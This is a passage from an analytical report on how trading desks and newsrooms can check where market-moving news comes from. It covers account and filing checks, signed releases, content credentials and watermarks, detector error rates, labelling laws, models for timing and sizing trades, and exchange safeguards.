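The filters that Zhang and Stadie tested classified each passage by its content and discarded a lot of genuine news along with the fakes. Wang and Saxena argue that content alone can never show whether a report is genuine, because a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest can read exactly like a real one. Evidence about who issued the report can distinguish them, but few designers have used it. In an earlier review of 15 academic designs for trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

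A trading desk or newsroom can check where a report or image came from in several ways. These checks take from a fraction of a second to several minutes, so it makes sense to start with the account that posted it and examine any pictures last.

### Accounts and logins

A program can almost instantly compare an account's handle with a list of approved accounts. A match rules out impersonators such as the fake Eli Lilly account, but it doesn't show who controls the account, so the hijacked Associated Press and SEC accounts would both have passed.

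Only the account's owner can make a hijacking less likely, partly through the choice of login protection. The SEC's intruders would have received a login code sent by text message, but not one from an app on the phone. But an app might not have protected the Associated Press, where an employee allegedly typed a password into a fake site. Someone who does that will probably type the code there too, and the attackers can use it at once. A hardware security key or a passkey resists both attacks because it doesn't depend on a phone number and works only at the genuine site's address.

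Readers can't see which protection an account uses, so a desk has to assume that any account on its approved list could have been hijacked.

### Official filings

Companies listed on US exchanges report major events to the SEC through a public database called EDGAR. A filing takes seconds to look up and is better evidence than a social media post, because submitting one requires a separate login. An intruder who had taken over only the company's X account couldn't submit a filing.

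The main drawback of checking a report against filings is that they often arrive after the news. US companies generally have four business days to report a major event, and many announcements need no filing at all. In the first ten minutes after the report that Walmart had partnered with Litecoin, the lack of a filing would have been weak evidence against it. The SEC's decision on bitcoin funds was an exception, because the agency publishes its orders before it posts about them on social media.

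A filing can also be false. In May 2015 someone used EDGAR to announce a takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon from a fictitious investment firm, and Avon's shares jumped. The filing was made in the supposed bidder's name, not Avon's, so a trader who checked only that it was on EDGAR would have been fooled.

### Signed releases

A company can sign a press release cryptographically. Its computer runs the text through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single comma in the release produces a different hash. The computer then combines the hash with a secret number, the company's private key, to make a signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm within milliseconds that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

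A desk that checks a signature still has to know whose key made it. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages on behalf of their domain, and the people who forged the Vinci release could have set up valid signatures for the domain they used, vinci.group. The check would then have confirmed that the message came from vinci.group, but not that the domain belonged to Vinci. A desk therefore needs a list, made in advance, of the domains and keys that companies use. Bloomberg's list did not yet include Vinci when the forgery arrived.

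A valid signature is not evidence that the text is true. If the US Energy Department had signed its mistaken post about a tanker escort, the signature would still have been valid.

### How a content credential is made, checked and lost

Content credentials apply the same method to pictures, video and sound. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each credential is a manifest, a set of signed statements about where a file came from, how anyone has edited it and whether AI was involved, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A camera makes one in four steps:

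1. It records statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the image data.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key.
4. It stores the manifest in the image file, with a certificate that links the key to the camera's maker.

Editing software that follows the standard adds a further manifest describing the changes.

A person who receives the file can check it in seconds with a program called a validator. The validator checks the signature against the public key in the certificate and confirms that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. It should also check that nobody has revoked the certificate. Finally, it computes the hash of the image again and compares it with the signed one. If every check passes, the signed statements and the part of the file covered by the hash haven't changed since signing.

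As with a press release, a valid credential doesn't make the content true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in a Microsoft study, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, that the credential is only as trustworthy as its signer. A camera can also produce a valid credential for a photograph of a fake image displayed on a screen.

Credentials are easy to lose by accident. When somebody uploads a picture, a social media platform usually compresses it and saves a new file without the manifest or the other metadata, the descriptive information attached to the original. A screenshot also loses the manifest, because it copies only what is visible. To keep credentials on a compressed picture, the platform would have to write and sign a new manifest that records the compression. With the old manifest, the picture would fail the last check because compression changes its hash.

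### Who uses them, and what a missing credential means

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with content credentials in October 2023. Young and colleagues list several later models, including the Nikon Z6 III, the Canon EOS R1 and Google's Pixel 10 phone. Adobe's editing software and many image generators can also attach credentials. The news agency AFP tested signed and watermarked photographs during the 2024 US presidential election.

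Platforms are further behind in preserving provenance credentials. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining the C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that, as of October, most ways of uploading a picture still removed the credential. Japanese television broadcasters can't carry credentials over the air.

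As long as most genuine pictures arrive without a credential, its absence is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a desk thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a picture is fake. Suppose also that 2 percent of genuine pictures reach the desk with a credential intact and that no fakes do. Finding no credential then raises the chance of a fake to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 20.3 percent.

If 95 percent of genuine pictures had an intact credential, the same discovery would raise it to

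0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83 percent.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating a missing credential as suspicious works only if people attach credentials to genuine content. For now, credentials are more useful for supporting a real picture than for exposing a fake. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, sees the technology's role shifting toward supporting real footage as AI video becomes impossible to tell from it.

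### Security tests of content credentials

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that a valid C2PA credential is weaker evidence than the standard's promoters suggest. Their team, which included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, did an independent security analysis and concluded that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures or journalism.

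Photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy, so a validator can comply with it and still accept a revoked certificate.

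Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without breaking the signature. An attacker could do this to make a real photograph of an old fire or explosion look recent, which is a common trick in false news. They changed the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro as well, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. That phone leaves the location outside the part of the file that the hash protects, so that users can remove it later.

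Some credentials fail without an attacker. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates are one cause of such failures. An investigator who wants to rely on a credential should therefore record the result when checking it.

Young and colleagues view signed credentials more favourably, rating them as resistant to forgery and recommending that social media show them by default. Microsoft helped to found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but much of the disagreement arises because Young and colleagues considered what a state-of-the-art implementation can do, while Golaszewski and colleagues tested products that people already use. Young and colleagues accept that an ordinary offline camera can't give high-confidence results unless its maker protects the key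 with secure hardware.

With the products in use now, a desk could reasonably treat a valid credential from a known news agency as good evidence, and one from an unknown person's camera as a reason to look further. Checking the file in two validators takes a few extra seconds and would have exposed a conflict in the Nikon case.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture that software can read but people can't see. Google's SynthID, for example, marks the output of the company's AI tools. Because the pattern is in the pixels and not the metadata, it can survive the compression that destroys a content credential. A desk with access to the right decoder can read it in seconds.

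Finding an image generator's watermark is good evidence that the picture came from that generator, but the absence of a watermark proves little because the forger may have used a different generator or removed the mark. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 competition on removing watermarks, which removed them almost perfectly with little damage to the images. They also cite work showing that ordinary AI editing can destroy watermarks designed to survive cropping and compression. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends using such editing as a standard stress test.

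An attacker could also forge an AI watermark on a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. A trading desk that rejected every watermarked picture could then miss a real explosion, which would be especially costly for anyone who had bet against the market falling.

Watermarks and credentials work better together. A generator or camera can store a copy of the signed manifest online and put the copy's reference number in the watermark. If a platform strips the manifest from the file, a validator can read the number and retrieve the copy. Young and colleagues found this combination the most promising, although they expect well-resourced attackers, such as governments, to defeat it.

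None of this helps much with text. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark and that detection gets worse on short passages. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text written by its Claude models. Such a mark may be useful in a long article, but a dozen-word headline has little room for a pattern, and anyone can retype it.

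### Detectors and rare fakes

AI-image detectors look for traces that generators leave behind, so they don't need a watermark or a credential. They can score any picture within seconds, which helps when screening a news feed. But fakes are a small share of what a busy desk receives, so many of the pictures they flag may be real.

Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 10 are fake. A detector catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine images:

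- true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Only 9.5 of about 509 alarms are right, or 1.9 percent. If staff spend two minutes on each alarm, they need 17 hours to find nine or ten fakes. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one genuine image in a thousand.

Measured error rates can be far higher than 5 percent. When Zhang and Stadie asked language models to spot fabricated news passages, the models flagged 46 percent of the genuine ones. That test involved text, but a detector with the same error rate would produce about 4,600 false alarms in this example.

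The same detector is much more useful on pictures that staff already doubt. If half of them are fake, 95 percent of the alarms are right. A desk should therefore use the detector only on pictures that are both surprising and important enough to move a price, and should not let it reject pictures automatically.

Even a correct alarm doesn't settle whether the event happened, as the video of Kharg Island showed.

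### Comparing a picture with the place

Staff can compare a picture with maps, satellite images and earlier photographs. This is the slowest check but often the most informative, taking minutes for a famous building and perhaps hours for a remote one. Hany Farid used this method on the fake Pentagon image.

Software can help detect recycled photographs by computing a picture's soft hash and searching a database for similar pictures. Unlike the hash in a signature, a soft hash stays the same after small changes such as compression. A match from three years ago shows that the photograph is old. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches, because different pictures can have the same soft hash.

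Comparing a picture with old photographs can expose an invented building but not confirm that a real one is still undamaged. The Lancaster picture appeared to show a real bridge, and old photographs would have confirmed the location, but Network Rail needed someone to look at the bridge that night. A live camera or the phone number of someone nearby is worth arranging in advance for places that matter to a trading desk's decisions.

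### Which labelling laws are in force

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, and organisations that publish deepfakes to tell viewers. Older AI systems had until 2 December to add the marks, and Jarovsky (2026) confirmed in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

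Several exceptions to the labelling rules matter for false news. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a person who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, unless they regularly earn money from such activity. The deepfake should still carry the provider's hidden mark. Newsrooms and other publishers don't have to label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed its substance or an editor controls it.

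California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the start of August 2026, and a rewritten version replaced it on 30 September. The new version applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, however few users it has. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), providers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio where technically feasible and offer a free tool for checking them. They no longer have to offer users a visible label.

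The law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which Young and colleagues consider beyond current technology. The free checking tools could help forgers, who can keep altering a picture until the tool no longer finds the mark. The new version lets providers limit access to prevent this.

The next phase of California's law may matter more to a news desk. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* requires large platforms to detect provenance data in the content they carry, keep it attached where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Keeping the data attached would address the loss of credentials on upload. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must build in hidden provenance marks, switched on by default, according to a California State Assembly summary. If platforms comply, a missing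 credential could eventually become useful evidence.

These laws apply to companies that make AI tools and platforms, but a forger can use a tool that leaves no mark. They also don't cover lies that people write themselves. Most of the market incidents compared earlier involved no known use of AI, so even perfect labelling would not have affected them.

### The checks applied to past incidents

The table shows which origin check each false report would have passed, and which evidence could have exposed it early.

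| Incident | Check it would have passed | Evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2013 | Account handle | A live view of the White House |
| Vinci, 2016 | Email signature for vinci.group | A list of Vinci's real domains |
| Litecoin, 2021 | Identity of the distributor | A missing Walmart signature, if Walmart always signed |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Missing credential, which was normal for real pictures | Photographs of the building |
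| SEC account, 2024 | Account handle | The missing order on the SEC's website |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | None, as it had no stated source at first | The recording of the interview |
| Lancaster bridge, 2025 | Old photographs of the bridge | A live camera or an inspection |
| Tanker escort, 2026 | Account handle and login | Shipping data or a witness |

Image credentials and watermarks would not have helped much in most of these cases, because the false claim was in the text. The Associated Press tweet, the SEC post and the tariff headline contained no picture that needed checking.

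### Signed channels for known issuers

Supporters of signed content can reply that breaking-news pictures are the hardest case, and that markets mostly move on announcements from a short list of companies, central banks and government agencies. A trading desk already knows these issuers, so it can store their public keys before any news arrives. Each issuer can also promise to sign everything it publishes.

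That promise is what gives a missing signature its force. If a company signs 99 percent of its releases, and a desk again starts with a 20 percent chance that a release is false, a missing signature raises the chance to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 96 percent.

Under such a system, the Vinci and Walmart forgeries and the false SEC post would all have stood out within a second, without anyone judging their content. A signature over plain text also avoids several flaws that Golaszewski and colleagues found, because it can cover the whole message, including the date. Revocation remains a problem, because an issuer whose key has been stolen needs a quick way to tell every desk, and every desk's software has to check for revoked keys.

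Issuers have good reason to sign their official announcements digitally, and the technology is old and cheap. Getting enough of them to sign everything is harder, and if a company often forgets, a missing signature is no evidence that its announcement is fake. Traders would also have to ignore unsigned posts from an issuer's social media accounts, even when prices were already moving.

Much market-moving news has no issuer who could sign it. Hassett's real remarks about tariffs came in a live television interview, so a desk that accepted only signed statements would have rejected the false headline but also missed the real remarks. News of an explosion has no issuer either. For reports like these, a desk has to look for a witness or a second source.

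## Deciding how long to wait and how much to risk

While a trading desk looks for a witness or a second source, it can act on the unconfirmed report, wait, or trade a small amount. A newsroom faces a similar choice about publishing.

### A model of waiting

Waiting reduces the profit from trading on a true report, because other traders move the price in the meantime. It also reduces the risk of trading on a false one, because somebody may expose it before the firm trades. How long the firm should wait depends on whether the profit or the risk falls faster, as a simple model illustrates.

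A report is false with probability *p*. Acting on it gains *g* if it is true and loses *L* if it is false. The gain decays at rate *a*, and corrections of false reports arrive at rate *c*. A firm that plans to act at time *t*, unless a correction appears first, can expect to earn

*V*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × *g* × e^(−*at*) − *p* × *L* × e^(−*ct*).

Each extra second of waiting costs the firm *a*(1 − *p*)*g*e^(−*at*) in lost profit and saves it *cpL*e^(−*ct*) in avoided losses. If *c* is greater than *a*, the best moment to act is when the two are equal:

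*t* = ln[*cpL* / (*a*(1 − *p*)*g*)] / (*c* − *a*),

or immediately if this is negative. If corrections are slower than the decay, waiting never helps. The firm should then act at once if *V*(0) is positive, and otherwise not at all.

Suppose that acting immediately on a report gains a trader 20 basis points if it is true and loses 100 if it is false. Suppose also that the gain decays with a mean time of 300 seconds, and that the mean correction time is 132 seconds, the time between the Associated Press hoax post and its first denial. For an unsourced post with a 30 percent chance of being false, the best wait is then 373 seconds, or about six minutes, which gains 2.3 basis points on average. Acting immediately would lose 16 basis points on average, and acting at any time in the first three minutes would still lose money. For a newswire item with a 2 percent chance of being false, the formula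 gives a negative wait, so the trader should act immediately.

These answers depend heavily on the two speeds. The table adds a correction time of 22 minutes, which is how long the 2025 tariff headline took to be corrected, and gives the expected gain in basis points in brackets.

| Mean time for the gain to decay | Mean time to a correction | Unsourced post, *p* = 0.3 | Newswire item, *p* = 0.02 |
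|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 132 seconds | Do not trade | Trade at once (17.6) |
| 5 minutes | 132 seconds | Wait 6 minutes (2.3) | Trade at once (17.6) |
| 5 minutes | 22 minutes | Do not trade | Trade at once (17.6) |
| 1 day | 22 minutes | Wait 1 hour 50 minutes (12.8) | Wait 42 minutes (18.7) |

The six-minute wait therefore depends on an unusually quick denial. Most of the hoaxes compared earlier lasted longer, and in those cases a trader with a five-minute advantage would have done better to ignore an unsourced post.

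A fund that holds positions for days or weeks can wait almost two hours for a denial and still keep most of the available gain. If such funds hold most automated money, as Vulkan told Pladson, the managers of most of that money have time to wait for a denial.

A firm doesn't have to fix its wait in advance. It can keep revising *p* as evidence arrives and act when *p* falls below

*ag* / (*ag* + *cL*),

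where *g* is the gain still available. In the six-minute example, this threshold starts at 8 percent. After six minutes only 5.8 of the 20 basis points remain, and the threshold has dropped to 2.5 percent. Evidence good enough for a trade in the first minute may therefore be too weak in the sixth.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a firm loses the same amount on a hoax however early it trades, which makes waiting look better than it is. After the 2013 post, a trader who sold in the first second, before prices had moved, and bought back after the recovery lost very little, while one who sold at the low lost almost 1 percent. Very fast traders therefore have less reason to fear a hoax than the model implies, and those who trade a minute or two later have more.

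A late trader also has to judge how much gain is left. In *Uncertainty about What's in the Price*, Peress and Schmidt (2023) model speculators who use recent price moves to judge whether their information is already in the price. In their model, market makers know that some people who buy after a rise are trading on stale news, so purchases after a rise move the price less than sales do. A firm that has waited while the price rose may therefore face lower trading costs when it buys, but partly because the market maker doubts that it knows anything new.

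The decay rate depends on how quickly other traders act. If most of them wait, prices move slowly and waiting costs little. If a few trade within milliseconds, the rest have to choose between trading at once and not trading. In the 2014 version of their model, Dugast and Foucault found that more speculators trade before checking when news is reliable or fast-trading technology is cheap. One firm can't slow the market by waiting, but an exchange can by imposing a delay on everyone.

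Dugast and Foucault's 2017 model also suggests that a patient firm, having checked the early signals, will tend to trade against the first price move when such signals are wrong more often than right, and to follow it when they are mostly right.

The value of *p* is the hardest to estimate, and a source's average record can be very misleading. Suppose a news agency's account truthfully reports an attack on the president once in 30 years, and a hijacker uses it to report a fake one equally often. Half of all such reports from that account are then false, even if fewer than one in ten thousand of its ordinary posts are. Raising *p* from 0.02 to 0.5 increases the best wait in the five-minute example from zero to nine and a half minutes. A firm should therefore estimate *p* for the kind of claim as well as for the source, because hijackers choose dramatic claims and true reports of such events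 are rare.

A predictable wait can also help a forger. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) models a decision-maker who waits for news about a risky option while an interested party may fake good news. In the model, good news is reliable if it arrives early. Its reliability collapses once a dishonest party has reason to start faking, then recovers as the final deadline approaches, because a dishonest party would probably have acted sooner. Market hoaxes differ from this model, but the timing of a confirmation matters in them too. A forger who knows that firms wait five minutes for a second report can supply a fake one before the five minutes are up. The forgers of the Vinci release did something similar with their false denial.

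### Testing whether two sources are independent

Independent confirmation can shorten the wait, but only if the second report would have been unlikely had the first been false. Suppose again that an unsourced post about an explosion has a 30 percent chance of being false. If the explosion were real, there might be a 60 percent chance that a separate witness posts a picture within a minute. If it were not, the chance of a convincing independent picture might be 2 percent. Seeing one lowers the chance that the report is false to

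0.3 × 0.02 / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4 percent,

which is low enough to trade on in the six-minute example. If the minute passes without a picture, the chance rises to 51 percent.

Reposts don't lower the chance that a report is false, because people share a believable false report about as readily as a true one. The Associated Press hoax drew thousands of reposts. The chance of falsehood therefore stays near 30 percent however many people repost the report. A program that assumed each repost was three times as likely if the report was true would put that chance below 0.2 percent after five reposts.

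Reposts can also disappear together. RT and ZeroHedge both deleted their posts of the fake Pentagon picture in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). Both had relied on the same picture, though they had seemed to be separate outlets.

A desk can test independence in a few steps:

1. Find out how each source knows. It may have a witness, a document, an official or a measurement, or it may only have read another report.
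2. Follow the citations back. If both lead to the same post, email or unnamed person, there is one source.
3. Compare the details. A shared mistake or an odd phrase suggests copying, while a separate witness usually adds something, such as another view of the same building.
4. Compare the times. A report published minutes after another may have been based on it, even if it doesn't say so.
5. Ask what a single attacker would have to control. Two accounts that share a password manager or a press office can fail together.

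If the desk can't complete the first two steps, it should treat the reports as a single source. This rule would have caught the circular sourcing of April 2025.

Software can detect identical wording quickly, but different wording is poor evidence that two reports are independent. Rewritten copies of one false article weakened the split retrieval that Zhang and Stadie tested. Such copies are easy to plant because the news archives that forecasting systems search include paid press-release wires and obscure sites. Counting publishers is better than counting articles, but an attacker can pay several wires to carry the same story.

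A program can mistake an accurate article about a false story for confirmation of that story. Peter Hafez, the chief data scientist at RavenPack, warned in 2023 that an algorithm may misread a reliable outlet's report about a fake explosion as news of a real one, according to El Cronista's Spanish translation of a Financial Times article. A program that looks for a second source therefore has to check whether that source asserts, repeats or rejects the claim.

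Rogow reports that the programs that stopped trading after the 2013 hoax had checked the location of tweets, whether tweets clustered, other verified sources and movements in the wider market. Location and clustering are useful checks, because a real explosion in central Washington would have produced many posts from people nearby. Market movements are much weaker evidence, because a hoax that other traders believe also moves prices.

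### How much to trade

Trading a small amount as a compromise between acting and waiting doesn't make a bad bet good. If the expected value is −16 basis points, a small order loses less money than a large one, but it still loses money on average.

When the expected value *V* is positive, the size of the order matters, because large orders move the price against the firm. Suppose each million dollars traded adds 2 basis points to the cost of the whole order. A firm that trades *N* million dollars then expects to earn *N*(*V* − 2*N*), which is greatest when *N* = *V*/4. For a newswire item worth 17.6 basis points, the best order is $4.4 million. If the chance of falsehood rises from 2 to 12 percent, the expected value of trading at once falls to 5.6 basis points and the best order to $1.4 million. At 30 percent, the best order is zero.

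A position limit can follow the same pattern, with a large limit for independently confirmed reports, a small one for reports from a single known source and a limit of zero for unsourced posts. The limit should fall faster than the source's reputation alone would justify, because *p* is itself a guess. It also needs a fixed maximum, however strong the evidence. If the price reversed by 10 percent instead of 1 on the $4.4 million trade, the firm would lose $440,000.

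The limit should cover everything the firm does because of one source, not just each order. A hijacker can post repeatedly, and a single false report can affect hundreds of securities. Most automated traders make many small bets, which limits their losses from unreliable sources, according to El Cronista. This works for routine errors about individual companies, but after a false report that the president has been injured, hundreds of small sales of different shares can all lose money at the same time.

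A firm can pause trading on much weaker evidence than it would need to place a trade. If it cancels its orders for a minute, it gives up a minute's profit, but if it sells, it may have to buy back at a higher price. After the 2013 hoax, The TRADE's *Don't make a hash of it!* pointed out that a news feed can act as a circuit breaker for a trading algorithm as well as a reason to trade. Pausing does, however, leave other traders with less liquidity.

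### Pre-trade controls and kill switches

Some limits on trading programs are compulsory. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, or the Market Access Rule, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), their systems must reject orders that

- would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit,
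- exceed set limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period, or
- appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a hedge fund can't raise its own limit during a scare. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, states in *Market Access* that the rule is meant to protect other traders and the financial system as well as the broker. *Market Access* does not mention a kill switch.

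The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange. The firm therefore has to know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have policies on their members' duty to operate a kill switch.

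A kill switch can't reverse trades that have already happened. EU firms' monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. If a program is selling $100,000 of shares a second, and an employee takes another fifteen seconds to understand the alert and stop it, the program will have sold $2 million by then.

Automatic limits are faster. Before a firm starts using an algorithm, the EU regulation requires it to set limits on the number of securities, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of exchanges. The firm's trading system must also shut off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. With a limit of ten orders of $100,000, the program above would have stopped at $1 million.

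In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance on how firms should apply these rules. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of control. A soft block warns a trader that an order is close to a limit, and the trader can override it, preferably with a deliberate step such as entering the order again. A trader can't override a hard block, even with somebody else's consent, or get around it by splitting the order. Changing the limit requires a thorough review that involves the risk and compliance staff.

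A firm could use both soft and hard blocks for unconfirmed news. A soft block would suit a report from one known source, since the trader may have good reason to believe it. Unsourced posts need a hard block, because traders will most want to override the limit when prices are already moving and the post seems to explain why.

Neither the US nor the EU rules require a firm to consider whether the news behind an order is true. An order to sell at the market price, within the size limit, will pass even if the report is a hoax. The US rule, which dates from 2010, did not prevent the fall in April 2013. Compulsory controls also apply to each firm or customer separately, so thousands of small accounts could react to the same false headline without any reaching a limit. This is why the $16,000 orders in Wang and Saxena's tests are a concern.

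The EU's compulsory stress tests have a similar gap. Firms must show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months, but they can pass without testing their programs on a false headline. ESMA's guidance describes retesting as good practice when a firm replaces a data feed or retrains a machine-learning component. A firm that adds social media posts to its feed could replay past hoaxes when it retests, alongside true reports of similar events, and record how the program responds.

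### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each trade helps if the person checks something the program could not. Suppose a member of staff takes 20 seconds to look at a live camera or call a contact, catches 80 percent of false reports and never rejects a true one. In the example of the unsourced post with a five-minute decay, the expected value becomes

14 × e^(−20/300) − 0.2 × 30 ≈ 7.1 basis points,

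compared with 2.3 for waiting six minutes for somebody else to deny it. If the gain decays in five seconds, the same check leaves the firm with an expected loss of 5.7 basis points. A firm that trades on such short-lived gains can't rely on human approval and has to restrict its sources instead.

A person who reads only the same headline before clicking "approve" adds little except delay. Accounts of 2013 differ on whether people did better than machines. Joe Anastasio of the consultancy Capco said that human traders had intervened in time while many high-frequency firms couldn't stop their programs, according to Markets Media's *Twitter Incident Highlights Need for Human Intervention*. But Richard Brown, who ran the automated news business at Thomson Reuters, told The TRADE that the fall was probably a human response to the tweet. Brown's company sold news to trading programs and so had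 reason to defend them, though Hunsader, who had no such product, also thought that people sold first. Neither Anastasio nor Brown cited order records. The trader who phoned a client near the White House is better evidence for human judgment, because the call produced information that wasn't in the tweet.

Human approval doesn't exempt a firm from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA's guidance treats trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any part of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a trader must authorise it. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the rules if no algorithm then executes the trade.

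### Newsroom rules

Many newsrooms require two sources before they publish a sensitive claim. This rule works only if editors count the origins of the claim rather than the outlets that reported it. A newsroom that relied on both Bloomberg and Dow Jones for the false Vinci news would have had only one source, a forged email.

A company announcement needs a different rule, because the company is the only possible source for much of what it announces. The important check is whether the company really issued the announcement. If Bloomberg's journalists had called Vinci's spokesman before publishing, they would have avoided running the false story. The same call would have delayed a true story by about two minutes.

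In the model's terms, a newsroom gains from being first but bears only part of the loss when it is wrong, and traders who believed the report bear the rest. Journalists under competitive pressure will therefore tend to publish sooner than is good for their readers. A fixed rule helps them resist that pressure, particularly if it requires someone to record who confirmed a story, and how, before it appears. At CNBC, having to enter that person's name might have stopped the tariff banner.

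A newsroom can also publish a claim and say plainly that nobody has confirmed it, as ForexLive did in April 2025. This is the equivalent of a small trade, and it works well for human readers. It is riskier in a feed for machines, because software may pick up the claim and ignore the warning. A news agency could add a separate field, which trading programs must read, to show whether a story is confirmed, or it could keep unconfirmed claims out of its fastest feed.

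### What firms changed after 2013, 2023 and 2025

Public evidence of changes at trading firms consists mostly of interviews, often with companies that sold data or software. Carrier Management reported that the analytics firm Knowsis said it had avoided sending clients every tweet to trade on even before the 2013 hoax. According to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*, another service sent its clients a second alert, warning that the White House report might be wrong, before the Associated Press announced the hack. The warning helped only clients who had not already traded on the first alert.

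Hunsader expected firms to become faster rather than more careful. He told Fortune (2013) that the hoax would probably speed up the development of news-reading technology, because traders had now seen how quickly a tweet could move prices. Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* (2013) reported that, a week after the hoax, the head of the US derivatives regulator said it showed a need to look at regulating automated trading.

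There is somewhat more evidence of change after the Pentagon image of 2023. For *Computer-driven trading firms fret over risks AI poses to their profits*, the Financial Times article that El Cronista translated, Steer and Fletcher (2023) interviewed quantitative investors and their suppliers. Yin Luo of Wolfe Research said developers were already building algorithms to compare several news sources, and he expected investors to rely more on reputable ones. A London fund executive expected traders to turn to data companies that combine many sources. A strategist at a large investment group said firms had controls to prevent bad data from causing forced sales. These are plans and assurances, and nobody gave figures for how often the new checks stopped a false report or delayed a true one.

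The best evidence about controls in general comes from the EU, where ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, following a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but practices differed and were "not always robust". The review concerned erroneous orders, so it doesn't show how many firms check the news behind an order.

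No trading firm appears to have said publicly what it changed after the tariff headline of April 2025. A firm could show progress by running its old and new programs on the same past hoaxes and true reports, then publishing how many hoaxes each program traded on and how many true reports each missed.

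## Setting trading halts and delays at the exchange

An exchange can halt trading for everyone, while a trading firm's limits apply only to its own orders. Most exchange halts respond to prices, not news, so nobody has to decide whether a report is true before a halt begins. For the same reason, a hoax that moves prices only a little doesn't trigger one, and a halt can end while people still believe the hoax.

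### The rules in force

The table lists the main US safeguards, with times in New York time. The price bands shown are for shares priced above $3, and they double for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Covers rises? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% between 9:30 and 15:25 | No | At least 15 minutes |
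| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | No | Rest of the day |
| Price band, large company | Price 5% from its recent average | Yes | 5 minutes, can be extended |
| Price band, smaller company | Price 10% from its recent average | Yes | 5 minutes, can be extended |
| S&P 500 futures, overnight | Move of 3.5% within an hour | Yes | 2 minutes |
| Oil, metal and cryptocurrency futures | Move of 10% within an hour | Yes | 2 minutes |
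| News halt | Important news about a company | Yes | Until the exchange reopens trading |

Exchanges base market-wide halts on how far the market has fallen from the previous day's close. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger only once a day, so after a halt at 7 percent, the next comes only if the fall reaches 13 percent.

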